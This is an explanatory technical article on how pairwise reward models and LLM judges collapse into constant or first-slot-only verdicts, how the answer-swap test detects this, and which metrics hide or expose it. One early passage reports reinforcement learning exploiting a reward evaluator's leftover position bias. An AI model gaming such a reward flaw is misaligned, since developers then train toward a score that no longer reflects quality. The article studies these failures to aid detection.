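# Constant and order-only outputs in learned evaluators, and the flip test that detects them

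## How evaluators learn from pairs, and what should happen when a pair is reversed

A learned evaluator is a model trained on example judgements to judge outputs, usually text from a language model. Most of those examples are pairwise labels, which record that one of two candidate answers is better or that the two tie. An evaluator trained this way can stop using the content of the candidates and instead give one constant output or prefer whichever candidate came first, and this failure is easy to overlook. The flip test checks for it by running the evaluator on a pair, swapping the two candidates, running it again, and seeing whether the preference reverses.

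The best-known use of learned evaluators is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the evaluator stands in for the people who supplied the labels. It scores a language model's outputs, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise those scores. Evaluators are also used after training. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to a question and keeps the one the evaluator rates highest. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes both uses. Developers also use evaluators to rank whole models, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) did when it used language models to judge chat assistants.

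A fault in the evaluator affects whatever depends on it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports Google DeepMind experiments in which the evaluator kept some bias towards one of the two positions in its input, even after the researchers had tried to train it out. Reinforcement learning easily exploited the remaining bias whenever the reward came from evaluating the pair in only one order.

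### One pair through a scalar scorer

Suppose a prompt asks for two rhymes for "moon". Answer *a* is "soon, loon", answer *b* is "stars, night", and a labeller marks *a* as better.

A scalar scorer never sees the two answers together. It reads the prompt with *a* and returns a number, then reads the prompt with *b* and returns another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design: a language model processes the text, and a small linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score, r. Say that r(a) = 2.0 and r(b) = 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into a probability:

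P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of both items' strengths. If an item with score r has strength e^r, this chance is the logistic function of the score difference.

Training then needs a penalty for predictions that disagree with the label. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the scorer gave to the actual winner:

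loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

For the rhyme pair the loss is about 0.31. If the scorer had rated *b* one point above *a*, the loss would have been 1.31, and with equal scores it would have been 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Each training step changes the model's weights to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's. The size of this push is one minus the probability given to the winner, or 0.27 here, so it is strongest when the scorer is badly wrong and fades as the gap grows in the right direction.

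The preference probability for a pair depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

### The same pair through a joint comparer

A joint comparer reads the prompt and both answers in one input, with one answer in the first slot and the other in the second, and outputs a verdict about the two. Singh and colleagues write this as a mapping from a question and two responses to a verdict, optionally preceded by a written explanation. Their prompt labels the candidates "Response A" and "Response B" and requires a final answer of A or B.

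Builders get a probability from such a model in different ways. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one design that joins the prompt and the two answers and puts a classification layer on the last token. Another design prompts a language model to output 1 or 2 and uses the raw score of one chosen token as the strength of preference. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the source of the rhyme task, limits its judges to a single token, A or B, and computes the probability from the log-probabilities of those tokens.

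Suppose the comparer sees *a* in the first slot and gives 0.73 to "the first is better", which is also the labelled verdict. If the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled verdict, the loss is 0.31, the same as for the scalar scorer. On this one presentation of the pair, the two evaluators' outputs are indistinguishable. Not every joint comparer is trained with this loss. Singh and colleagues train theirs on written judgements that reached the correct verdict, in some recipes paired with judgements that did not.

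A joint comparer is more complex than a scalar scorer, but it can represent a cycle in which *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*. A scalar scorer cannot, because it puts all candidates on one line from worst to best. Zhang and colleagues argue that human preferences sometimes cycle. Joint comparison also takes more computation. Sixteen candidates take 16 readings with a scalar scorer, but comparing every pair jointly takes 120, or 240 if each pair is read in both orders.

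### What reversal should do

Now show the same two answers with *b* first. The better answer is still "soon, loon", but it sits in the second slot, so the correct label changes from "first" to "second". An evaluator that judges the answers should change its output to match. If it gave 0.73 to the first slot before, it should give 0.27 now. This property is antisymmetry:

P(first better | a, b) = 1 − P(first better | b, a)

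Here P(first better | a, b) is the evaluator's probability that the first candidate is better when *a* is in the first slot and *b* is in the second. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, states the property in this form for preference classification.

The same condition is often easier to use in log-odds. Let g(a, b) be the logarithm of P/(1 − P), which is zero at even odds, positive when the evaluator favours the first slot and negative when it favours the second. Replacing P with 1 − P turns the fraction upside down and so changes the sign of its logarithm. Antisymmetry therefore becomes:

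g(a, b) = −g(b, a)

If both slots hold the same text, g(a, a) must equal its own negative, so it must be zero and the evaluator should output exactly 0.5. This can be checked without a label. If the evaluator can also declare a tie, a tie in one order should remain a tie in the other. Antisymmetry constrains only the two orders of a single pair, so it still allows cycles, such as preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a.

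When an evaluator learns from pairs, the labels "first" and "second" only record how somebody happened to write the comparison down. This differs from an ordinary yes-or-no problem such as spam filtering, where the two classes are different kinds of thing and a dataset may contain many more of one than the other. The records "*a* then *b*, first is better" and "*b* then *a*, second is better" report the same judgement, so they count as one datum. For this reason, *RewardUQ* includes every comparison in both directions, with the label inverted in the second, when it measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* uses the equivalence in training, where half of the loss comes from the winner in the first slot with the label "first", and half from the winner in the second slot with the label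 "second".

A scalar scorer obeys the rule automatically because it scores each candidate separately, so it can't be biased towards either position. Its log-odds are r(a) − r(b), and swapping the candidates gives r(b) − r(a), which is the same number with the opposite sign. This is true however well or badly r measures quality. Even a constant r passes, with log-odds of zero in both orders. If a scalar scorer fails a flip test, the likely cause is a bug in the surrounding code or random variation between runs.

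Nothing of the kind protects a joint comparer. To the model, *a* followed by *b* and *b* followed by *a* are two different inputs, and no equation ties the two outputs together. Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the architecture of language models. Position encodings mark where each token stands, and under causal attention each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the second answer with the first already in view, and never the other way round. Shuffling the order of candidates during training reduces the effect, but Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting output as still highly asymmetric. (It is possible to build the sign change into the network, as *Predicting pairwise preferences between TTS audio stimuli using parallel ratings data* (2022) did for synthetic speech.)

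Suppose the comparer gives the first slot 0.73 when *a* is there and 0.60 when *b* is there. The two numbers should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.33. Worse, the comparer picks the first slot both times, so it ranks each answer above the other.

The log-odds show how much of this comes from the answers and how much from the slots. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of where readers prefer advertisements in chatbot answers, fits a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term, δ, for presentation order. The log-odds that the first candidate beats the second are the difference between their log-strengths, plus δ. Exchanging the candidates reverses the sign of the difference and leaves δ unchanged. The comparer's log-odds for the first candidate were 1.0 in one order and 0.4 in the other, so the answers' log-strengths differ by 0.3 and δ is 0.7. The comparer favours the right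 answer, but it favours the first slot more than twice as strongly.

### Constant output, order-only output and position bias

An evaluator's output is constant if it gives the same verdict, probability or score for every input. For example, a scalar scorer might give 1.3 to every answer, or a joint comparer might return 0.5 for every pair.

An order-only output is a preference that depends only on the slot, not on the content. For example, a joint comparer might answer "A" to every pair. Its output is also constant, since the verdict never changes. The probability behind the verdict need not be constant. A comparer may put 0.6 on the first slot for one pair and 0.9 for another, and still choose the first slot every time.

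Position bias is a milder, partial pull towards one slot in an evaluator that still uses content, like the comparer in the rhyme example. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found it in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model that was among the most position-biased judges in the study. The model's verdicts on repeated runs agreed almost perfectly (0.992, the highest of any judge in the study), so random variation cannot explain much of the bias. Its agreement with the reference labels of JudgeBench, a benchmark for judges, was poor (0.289 on a scale where zero is chance), but content evidently still had some effect.

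Published reversal rates vary widely. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and found that 25.3 per cent of judgements failed to invert for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2 per cent for Llama 3 8B. Ai and colleagues tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and even the most stable reversed about a quarter of its decisions. Their benchmark is hard because the candidates in each pair differ little except in where the advertisement appears, so position can easily overturn a weak preference for content. These figures come from general models prompted to act as judges, and an evaluator trained on pairwise labels may do better or worse.

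All of these are faults in the evaluator; a system under evaluation that gives the same answer to every question is a different problem.

### Names for the check

The flip test has no settled name. Ai and colleagues call it a "presentation-swap test" and report a swap error, the share of comparisons in which a verdict of A does not become B, B does not become A, or a tie does not stay a tie. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* uses the term "answer-order swap". *From Generation to Judgment*, a 2024 survey, uses "swapping operation" for a procedure that also records a tie whenever the two orders give different verdicts. "Swap test" works as shorthand for any of them.

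Swap consistency is the share of pairs on which the same candidate wins in both orders, or a tie stays a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* calls a measure of this kind "consistency", and *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine-translation judging, calls it "position consistency". The formula in *FiRE* counts the pairs for which the judge's output is equal in the two orders. "Output" here has to mean the winning translation. If the code compares slot letters instead, an evaluator that always answers "A" scores 100 per cent, and a perfectly antisymmetric one scores zero.

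Both-order accuracy is stricter, because the verdict must also be correct each time. Singh and colleagues report it as "consistent accuracy".

The word "flip" also has different meanings in different papers. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), a position flip is a change of preferred response when the candidates change places, which is a failure of the flip test. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the "flip rate" measures how unstable a judge's verdicts are over repeated trials of the same pair in the same order, so a judge that always answers "A" would look perfectly stable. FLIP, in capitals, is a reward method from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) and doesn't involve exchanging candidates. A language model infers the instruction from the response, and the response is rewarded according to how closely the inferred instruction matches the real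 one.

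## How training produces an evaluator that ignores its input

Training adjusts an evaluator to make its outputs match the labels. If the labels follow a simple pattern, such as the better answer usually coming first, the evaluator can match many of them without reading the candidates. Reinforcement learning can then turn a mild imbalance into a fixed verdict. Similar failures can also come from faulty code, lopsided examples in the evaluator's prompt, or training objectives that use no labels.

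### Unbalanced slots

Take a joint comparer, and suppose the better candidate is in the first slot in a share q of the training pairs. Suppose also that the comparer ignores the candidates and gives the same probability p to "the first is better" every time. Its loss is −ln p when the first candidate is better and −ln(1 − p) when the second is, so the average loss is:

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

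The derivative is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. An evaluator that ignores content therefore minimizes its loss by always outputting q, and that loss is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

With balanced slots, this loss is 0.693, the same as assigning probability 0.5 to each option. At q = 0.7 it is 0.611. The comparer achieves this reduction by learning only how the dataset was arranged, although on a training curve the drop looks like it is learning to judge the options.

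A constant output is also easy to learn. A network can usually shift its log-odds on all inputs through a single bias term. If p is the predicted probability that the first candidate is better, each pair pushes that term up by 1 − p when the first candidate is better and down by p when it isn't. The average push is therefore q − p, where q is the share of pairs in which the first candidate is better. At the start of training, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, this is 0.2, in the same direction batch after batch. The weights that respond to content get pushes that vary from pair to pair and partly cancel, so a comparer will probably learn the slot imbalance before it learns much else.

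If q is below 1, a comparer that reads the candidates can still reach a lower loss than the constant, so further training may teach it to use content. It will keep a preference for the first slot all the same. Suppose that labellers prefer *a* to *b* with probability c, and that whoever built the dataset put the winner first with probability q, whatever the content. Among the records with *a* in the first slot, *a* is the winner in a share proportional to cq and *b* in a share proportional to (1 − c)(1 − q). The log-odds that the first candidate is better are then:

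ln(c/(1 − c)) + ln(q/(1 − q))

The left-hand term comes from the content, and the right-hand term corresponds to the order term δ that Ai and colleagues fitted. A comparer that learns this dataset perfectly acquires a position bias of exactly ln(q/(1 − q)).

| Share of pairs with the better candidate first (q) | Loss of the best constant output | Log-odds added to the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
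| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 4.60 |
| 1 | approaches 0 | grows without limit |

For the rhyme pair, where the difference in content contributed log-odds of about 1.0, a comparer trained at q = 0.7 would give the first slot a probability of 0.86 when it holds the better answer and 0.46 when it holds the worse one. It picks the better answer both times, but only narrowly in the second case. At q = 0.9 the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.77, so the comparer picks the first slot both times, even though it has learnt the labellers' preferences perfectly.

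At q = 1, every label is "first", so there is nothing to learn from the content. The gradient for every weight is proportional to 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as the comparer becomes more certain of "first". More training on the same data can't repair the comparer.

Such a dataset would be easy to create by accident. Preference datasets commonly store a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer for each prompt, and a script that always puts the chosen answer first gives q = 1. Papers often use the same convention in their notation. *J4R* (2025), which trains a pairwise judge, assumes without loss of generality that the response y₁ is the better one. This is harmless in an equation, but not if someone copies it into a prompt template. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) avoids the problem by training its judge on every pair in both orders, which fixes q at 0.5.

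A scalar scorer can't use the imbalance to lower its loss. If it gives every answer the same score, its loss is 0.693 at any value of q.

A brief search found no published case of a pairwise evaluator that had collapsed completely, from slot imbalance or any other cause. The account above therefore rests on reasoning rather than on an observed failure. Developers who find such a bug may well fix it without writing it up.

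### Rewards for right and wrong verdicts

Many recent evaluators write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The reward usually depends only on whether the final verdict matches the label, as *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model this way to predict which of two research ideas will have more impact, with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

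With a right-or-wrong reward, even a slight imbalance in the order of candidates favours a constant answer from a content-blind evaluator. If the evaluator answers "first" with probability p whatever it reads, and the first candidate is better with probability q, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is linear in p with slope 2q − 1, so whenever q is above one half, the best content-blind policy is to answer "first" every time. If 56.5 per cent of the better candidates were in the first slot, the logarithmic loss would move p to 0.565, whereas the reward would move it to 1.

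A similar problem has occurred in practice, though with single reasoning steps rather than pairs. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads a maths problem, the reasoning so far and one new chunk of reasoning, then writes an analysis and declares the chunk right or wrong. To label each chunk, they had a model complete the solution 16 times from that point. Under one of their labelling rules, a chunk counted as correct if at least one completion reached the right answer. With the smaller of their two models, this lenient rule labelled 70.2 per cent of the samples "correct". In early experiments they found that such an imbalance could make the judge degenerate, since it could earn a high reward by answering "correct" most of the time.

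Xiong and colleagues responded by discarding examples from the larger class until the two were equal, and then tested what happens without this step. They scored the judges on ProcessBench, a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, or a statement that there is none. Their summary score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, whose labels came from the change in success rate before and after each chunk, it fell from 60.5 with balancing to 47.9 without. The separate accuracies show how:

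| Problem set | Flawed solutions, balanced | Flawed solutions, unbalanced | Sound solutions, balanced | Sound solutions, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5 | 42.5 | 80.0 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 41.6 | 72.6 | 80.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.2 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 65.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4 | 29.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 |

A judge that always answered "correct" would score 0 on flawed solutions and 100 on sound ones. The unbalanced judge moved toward those scores on three of the four sets. On the fourth, Omni-MATH, it lost accuracy on flawed solutions and gained none on sound ones. It still located between 29 and 43 per cent of the first errors. Xiong and colleagues write that online training strengthened the bias and eventually led to "model collapse", but their published accuracies show a strong bias rather than a constant output.

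The imbalance can be smaller than 70 per cent. Xiong and colleagues report 56.5 per cent positive examples in one configuration with the labelling rule based on the change in success rate.

A pairwise judge trained the same way would always answer "first" instead of "correct". Nobody seems to have published the equivalent experiment, in which the better response is deliberately placed in one slot more often, but the expected reward has the same form, so there is little reason to think pairwise judges would be safer.

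### Why a collapsed evaluator stays collapsed

The judges in both *StepWiser* and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm. For each input, GRPO samples a group of outputs and compares their rewards with one another. An output's advantage, which determines whether training makes that output more or less likely, is:

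advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts on one pair, A, A, A and B, and the label is B. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each A gets an advantage of −0.58 and the B gets +1.73. This is a useful correction because the only correct verdict gets the largest advantage.

If all four verdicts are A, they all get the same reward, which is 1 if the label is A and 0 otherwise. Each reward then equals the mean, so the numerator of the advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so an implementation needs some way to avoid dividing zero by zero. *JudgeLRM* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage exactly zero. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025)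 omits the division, and the advantage is still zero.

A judge that answers A to everything therefore learns nothing from being wrong. Its written reasoning may differ from sample to sample, but this doesn't help, because the reward looks only at the final verdict. (The model that Zhu and colleagues trained had a graded reward. It predicted the share of people who would choose a gamble, and lost reward in proportion to its error, so two predictions tied only if their errors were equal. A right-or-wrong reward has just two values, and ties are common.)

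A judge that samples its verdicts can still move away from a constant answer, because it will occasionally produce a different one. But the training signal shrinks quickly as the judge becomes more consistent. If the judge answers A with probability 0.9, about 66 per cent of groups of four are unanimous and provide no signal. At 0.99 the figure is 96 per cent, and at 0.999 it is 99.6 per cent. Xiong and colleagues used groups of four and batches of 1,024 prompts. In a batch of that size, a judge at 0.99 would have about 40 groups to learn from, and a judge at 0.999 would have about four.

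They ran into this problem in their first experiments. The variety of the judge's outputs fell rapidly, especially with the 7-billion-parameter model, until all four responses to a prompt gave the same verdict. The gradients went to zero, and performance stopped improving after about 200 training steps. To fix this, they raised the limit on how much a single update can increase an output's probability from 20 to 28 per cent, so that the probability of rare verdicts could rise faster. They kept the limit on decreases at 20 per cent.

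A judge that gives four identical verdicts on each pair may still give different verdicts on different pairs, and if it is right every time, there is nothing to correct. The zero-advantage argument explains why training doesn't fix an evaluator that has already collapsed, but the collapse itself still needs another cause, such as an unbalanced dataset.

Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model. This penalty still acts when every advantage is zero, and it pulls the judge back towards the reference model regardless of the labels. The reference model may or may not use content well.

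The same arithmetic applies to a language model that trains on an evaluator's scores. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a judge's score for a reasoning trace with the chance that the trace leads to successful execution. It proves that if the judge gives every trace in a group the same score, the expected reward ranks the traces exactly as execution success alone would. Training continues, and may even make progress, because the execution signal remains. If a constant judge were the only source of reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would stop learning, which is easier to notice.

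### Objectives without labels

Human labels for every step of a solution are expensive, so some researchers try to train evaluators without them. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train an evaluator to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, using only a language model's existing judgments. Like the evaluator in *StepWiser*, theirs judges single steps rather than pairs.

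The method marks each step of a solution with a plus or a minus and measures the probability the language model assigns to those marks. To improve the judgements, it places about 13 marked solutions in a single input, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. The evaluator proposes where the first error in each solution is, and reinforcement learning rewards proposals to which the language model assigns a high joint probability.

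Language models are very good at continuing a pattern. If every solution so far has a minus after its first step, the model predicts a minus there in the next one too, whether or not the step is wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues observed at least two degenerate labelings that scored highly. One marked the first step of every solution as an error, and the other marked no errors at all. Both are constant outputs, and the objective rewarded them because the labels agreed with one another.

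Their correction penalises uniform labelling. Each solution with T steps gets a weight of 1 + log √(T + 1). The method adds up the weights of all solutions whose proposed label is one of the two extremes, and subtracts any excess over 75 per cent of the batch's total weight. In a batch of 13 solutions of equal length, the penalty starts at the tenth extreme label.

The penalty can apply even when every label is correct, as it would if 12 of the 13 solutions really had no errors. Gadetsky and colleagues describe it as a weak safeguard against severe collapse, and changing the threshold made no significant difference to their results.

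They also add an entropy term that rewards the evaluator for uncertain predictions. When the weight on this term was too low, entropy fell almost to zero by step 400, and this run achieved the highest joint scores of the three they compared. Low entropy means only that the evaluator was sure of its answer on each solution. Even so, the result is a reason not to choose between training runs by the value of the objective. When the weight was too high, the predictions stayed close to uniform. With an intermediate weight and the penalty, the trained evaluator beat the same language model used as a prompted judge on all four ProcessBench sets, for example by 42.7 to 29.4 on OlympiadBench, so the method as a whole did not collapse.

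A pairwise version would face a similar danger, since a long run of comparisons marked "first" is an easy pattern to continue. Unlike single steps, though, pairs can be presented in both orders. Marking them all "first" then makes each candidate better than the other, a contradiction that a training method can detect, but marking them all as ties creates no contradiction.

### Skewed examples in the prompt

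An evaluator can also become biased toward one verdict after training. Developers often put a few worked examples in its prompt, and the balance of verdicts in those examples can affect the verdicts it gives.

Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. They varied how many of the four examples in the prompt were acceptances, and did no training. They used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets in every condition, and compared the judge's acceptance rate with a consensus of two human annotators, using another language model to settle disagreements.

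On the NExT-QA dataset, the human consensus accepted 56.5 per cent of the answers. With two accepted and two rejected examples in the prompt, the judge accepted 55.5 per cent with one set of examples and 55.0 per cent with another. With three accepted examples and one rejected, it accepted 86.0 per cent and made 66 false acceptances against 7 false rejections. The opposite skew, with one accepted example and three rejected, had no matching effect, and the judge accepted 58.0 per cent. The pattern was the same on the other dataset, MSVD-QA, where the human consensus accepted 63.5 per cent. The judge accepted 83.0 per cent when the examples were skewed towards acceptance and 64.0 per cent when they were skewed towards rejection.

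The size of the jump is convincing, but its cause is less certain. There was only one skewed set in each direction, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types from the others. Ahmad and colleagues reply that accuracy differs by only about nine points between question types, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points. They also note that in prompts with a single example, an acceptance gave higher rates than a rejection, by 5 points on one dataset and 7 on the other. This second argument is weak, because rates with a single example varied by up to 18 points depending on the example.

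Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect is one-sided because the judge already leans towards acceptance, so examples of acceptance strengthen the lean while examples of rejection first have to overcome it. They present this as an interpretation, and they did not record the scores behind each "Yes" and "No", which would have allowed a direct test. The figures for balanced prompts don't obviously support it, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of the four cases.

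Even at its worst, this judge rejected 14 per cent of the answers, so its output was biased but not constant. The study did not include pairwise judges, so it does not show whether four examples that all end in "A" would bias a joint comparer towards the first slot. This would be easy to test.

### Faults in the code around a scalar scorer

The software that runs a scalar scorer can also make the score depend on something other than the text. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post in the machine-learning newsletter Interconnects, documents such faults in detail. RewardBench is a benchmark and toolkit for reward models, and the post began with a bug report from a user who had run the same model on the same dataset three times, changing only the number of texts processed together. The model's agreement with the preference labels was 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480.

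One cause was a fault in how a widely used software library processed batches for DeBERTa, an older type of language model. Five copies of the same text should have received the same score, but they received −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57, and the library gave no warning. This is the opposite of a constant output, where different texts receive the same score.

Another fault involved the end-of-text token, where such a scorer reads its score. With one Mistral-based reward model, the code that shortened long inputs cut off this token and didn't put it back, so nothing marked where to read the score. Interconnects also reports that many reward models have the wrong number of output classes (a scorer needs exactly one), and that the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turn from the model's, adds further variation.

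None of these faults produced constant scores in the tests the post describes. An older OpenAssistant reward model with the wrong number of classes still scored preferred answers about 0.82 points higher than rejected ones on average, and agreed with the labels about 60 per cent of the time. The model from the original bug report agreed with the labels less than 50 per cent of the time and showed almost no average gap between preferred and rejected answers, but its scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 3. Interconnects puts the unavoidable error after some small fixes at 1 to 3 per cent on most results. So this case is evidence of noise, except for the lost end token, where the post shows the damaged input but not the resulting scores.

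Under causal attention, the first token of a text has nothing before it, so a scorer that took its score from that position would give the same score to every text that begins with the same token. Truncation could also hide the answers from the scorer. If a prompt is so long that both answers are cut off entirely, the scorer receives the same text twice and returns a tie. Its scores would still vary from one prompt to the next, so a developer who looked only at the spread of scores across the dataset would see nothing wrong.

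## Why the usual metrics can look acceptable

Suppose the better candidate is in the first slot in 700 of a test set's 1,000 pairs, and a joint comparer assigns "first" a probability of 0.7 for every pair. Training on data with the same imbalance can produce this output. If one script prepares both the training and test data, the test set will share the imbalance, and several common metrics will look acceptable.

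### Metrics that look good

Accuracy is 70 per cent, because the comparer is right on all 700 pairs whose better candidate comes first.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With "first" as the positive class, precision is the share of "first" verdicts that are correct (700 of 1,000), and recall is the share of "first" labels that the comparer matches (700 of 700):

F1 = 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.82

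The same verdicts have an F1 of 0.82 if "first" is the positive class and 0 if "second" is, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

Calibration error measures the gap between the predicted probability that the first candidate is better and how often it really is, among pairs given the same prediction. Here the comparer predicts 0.7 for every pair, and the first candidate is better in 70% of them, so the calibration error is zero even though the comparer can't tell any two candidates apart.

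The log loss is 0.611, which looks like an improvement on the 0.693 of a comparer that gives 0.5 to every pair.

The last two results depend on the constant being 0.7. A judge that collapsed under a right-or-wrong reward might put 0.99 on "first" every time, which would give a calibration error of 0.29 and a log loss of 1.39. Accuracy and F1 would stay the same. Including every pair in both directions, as *RewardUQ* does for calibration, also exposes the constant 0.7. The first candidate is then better exactly half the time, so calibration error rises to 0.2 and log loss to 0.780, which is worse than guessing.

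### Metrics that expose the constant

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class. The comparer gets 100 per cent of the "first" pairs right and none of the "second" pairs, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as a coin toss.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rates:

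kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The comparer always outputs "first" and 70 per cent of the labels are "first", so chance agreement is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. Observed agreement is also 0.7, so kappa is 0.

The Matthews coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and labels, with both coded as 0 or 1. If the verdicts never vary, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and software often returns 0 by convention. Returning 0 is reasonable because constant verdicts can't correlate with anything, but it hides useful information. An undefined coefficient means that either the verdicts or the labels never varied.

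A count of the verdicts is simpler than any of these. A result of 1,000 "first" and 0 "second" needs no statistics to interpret.

### When all the winners come first, or half of them

The same comparer gets very different results if the test set has a different arrangement:

| Metric | 700 of 1,000 winners first | All winners first | 500 of 1,000 winners first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 100% | 50% |
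| F1 for "first" | 0.82 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.357 | 0.780 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | undefined | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | undefined | undefined | undefined |

The middle column shows the most dangerous case. When a test set always puts the preferred answer first, the constant comparer, which always picks the first answer, scores 100 per cent. A comparer that reads the answers and judges 80 per cent of pairs correctly, whichever answer comes first, scores only 80 per cent. Anyone choosing between the two on accuracy would therefore pick the constant comparer, even though it ignores the answers.

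The metrics that exposed the constant in the first column can't detect it here, because no pair has the label "second". Balanced accuracy has to average 100 per cent with zero divided by zero, and an implementation that averages only over the classes present would report 100 per cent. Kappa is also zero divided by zero, since observed and chance agreement are both 1. Counting verdicts can't distinguish a constant evaluator from an accurate one, because "first" is the correct answer every time. Counting labels does reveal the problem, since all of them are "first".

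The 50 per cent accuracy on the balanced set is correct but ambiguous, because a developer could easily attribute it to a hard task rather than a faulty evaluator. Working evaluators do score near this level. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of automated judges for generated images, reports 54.0 per cent for ImageReward, a scalar scorer, on the text-to-image part of the MM-RewardBench2 benchmark. On a balanced set, the verdict count distinguishes the two cases, since a working evaluator that scores poorly on hard pairs will normally still give both answers.

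### The argument for balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should use balanced accuracy to choose judges that read one response at a time and decide, for example, whether it breaks a safety rule. Developers use such judges to estimate how often each model breaks the rule, and then compare the models.

Let x be the true rate of violations. Suppose a judge flags a share t of the real violations and a share f of the harmless responses. The rate it reports is:

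y = t·x + f·(1 − x)

The difference between two models' reported rates is (t − f) times the difference between their true rates. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags everything or nothing, which gives every model the same reported rate. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

Collot and colleagues illustrate this with two judges tested on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3 per cent were violations. Judge A caught 76 per cent of the violations and cleared 85 per cent of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.917, higher than either judge's.

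They object to kappa because it changes with the share of violations in the test set, as their own example shows. The published counts give a kappa of 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B, so kappa, like accuracy, ranks B higher. All the chance-corrected metrics can detect a constant judge when both classes are present, but they can rank two working judges differently.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2 per cent of scenarios, against 67.5 per cent for accuracy and 61.7 per cent for F1. The simulation drew t and f independently and evenly between 0 and 1, which makes half of the judges worse than chance, so the size of the advantage may be different for real judges. The algebra is the stronger argument, although it assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every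 model's responses. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge which favours its own model family would break this assumption.

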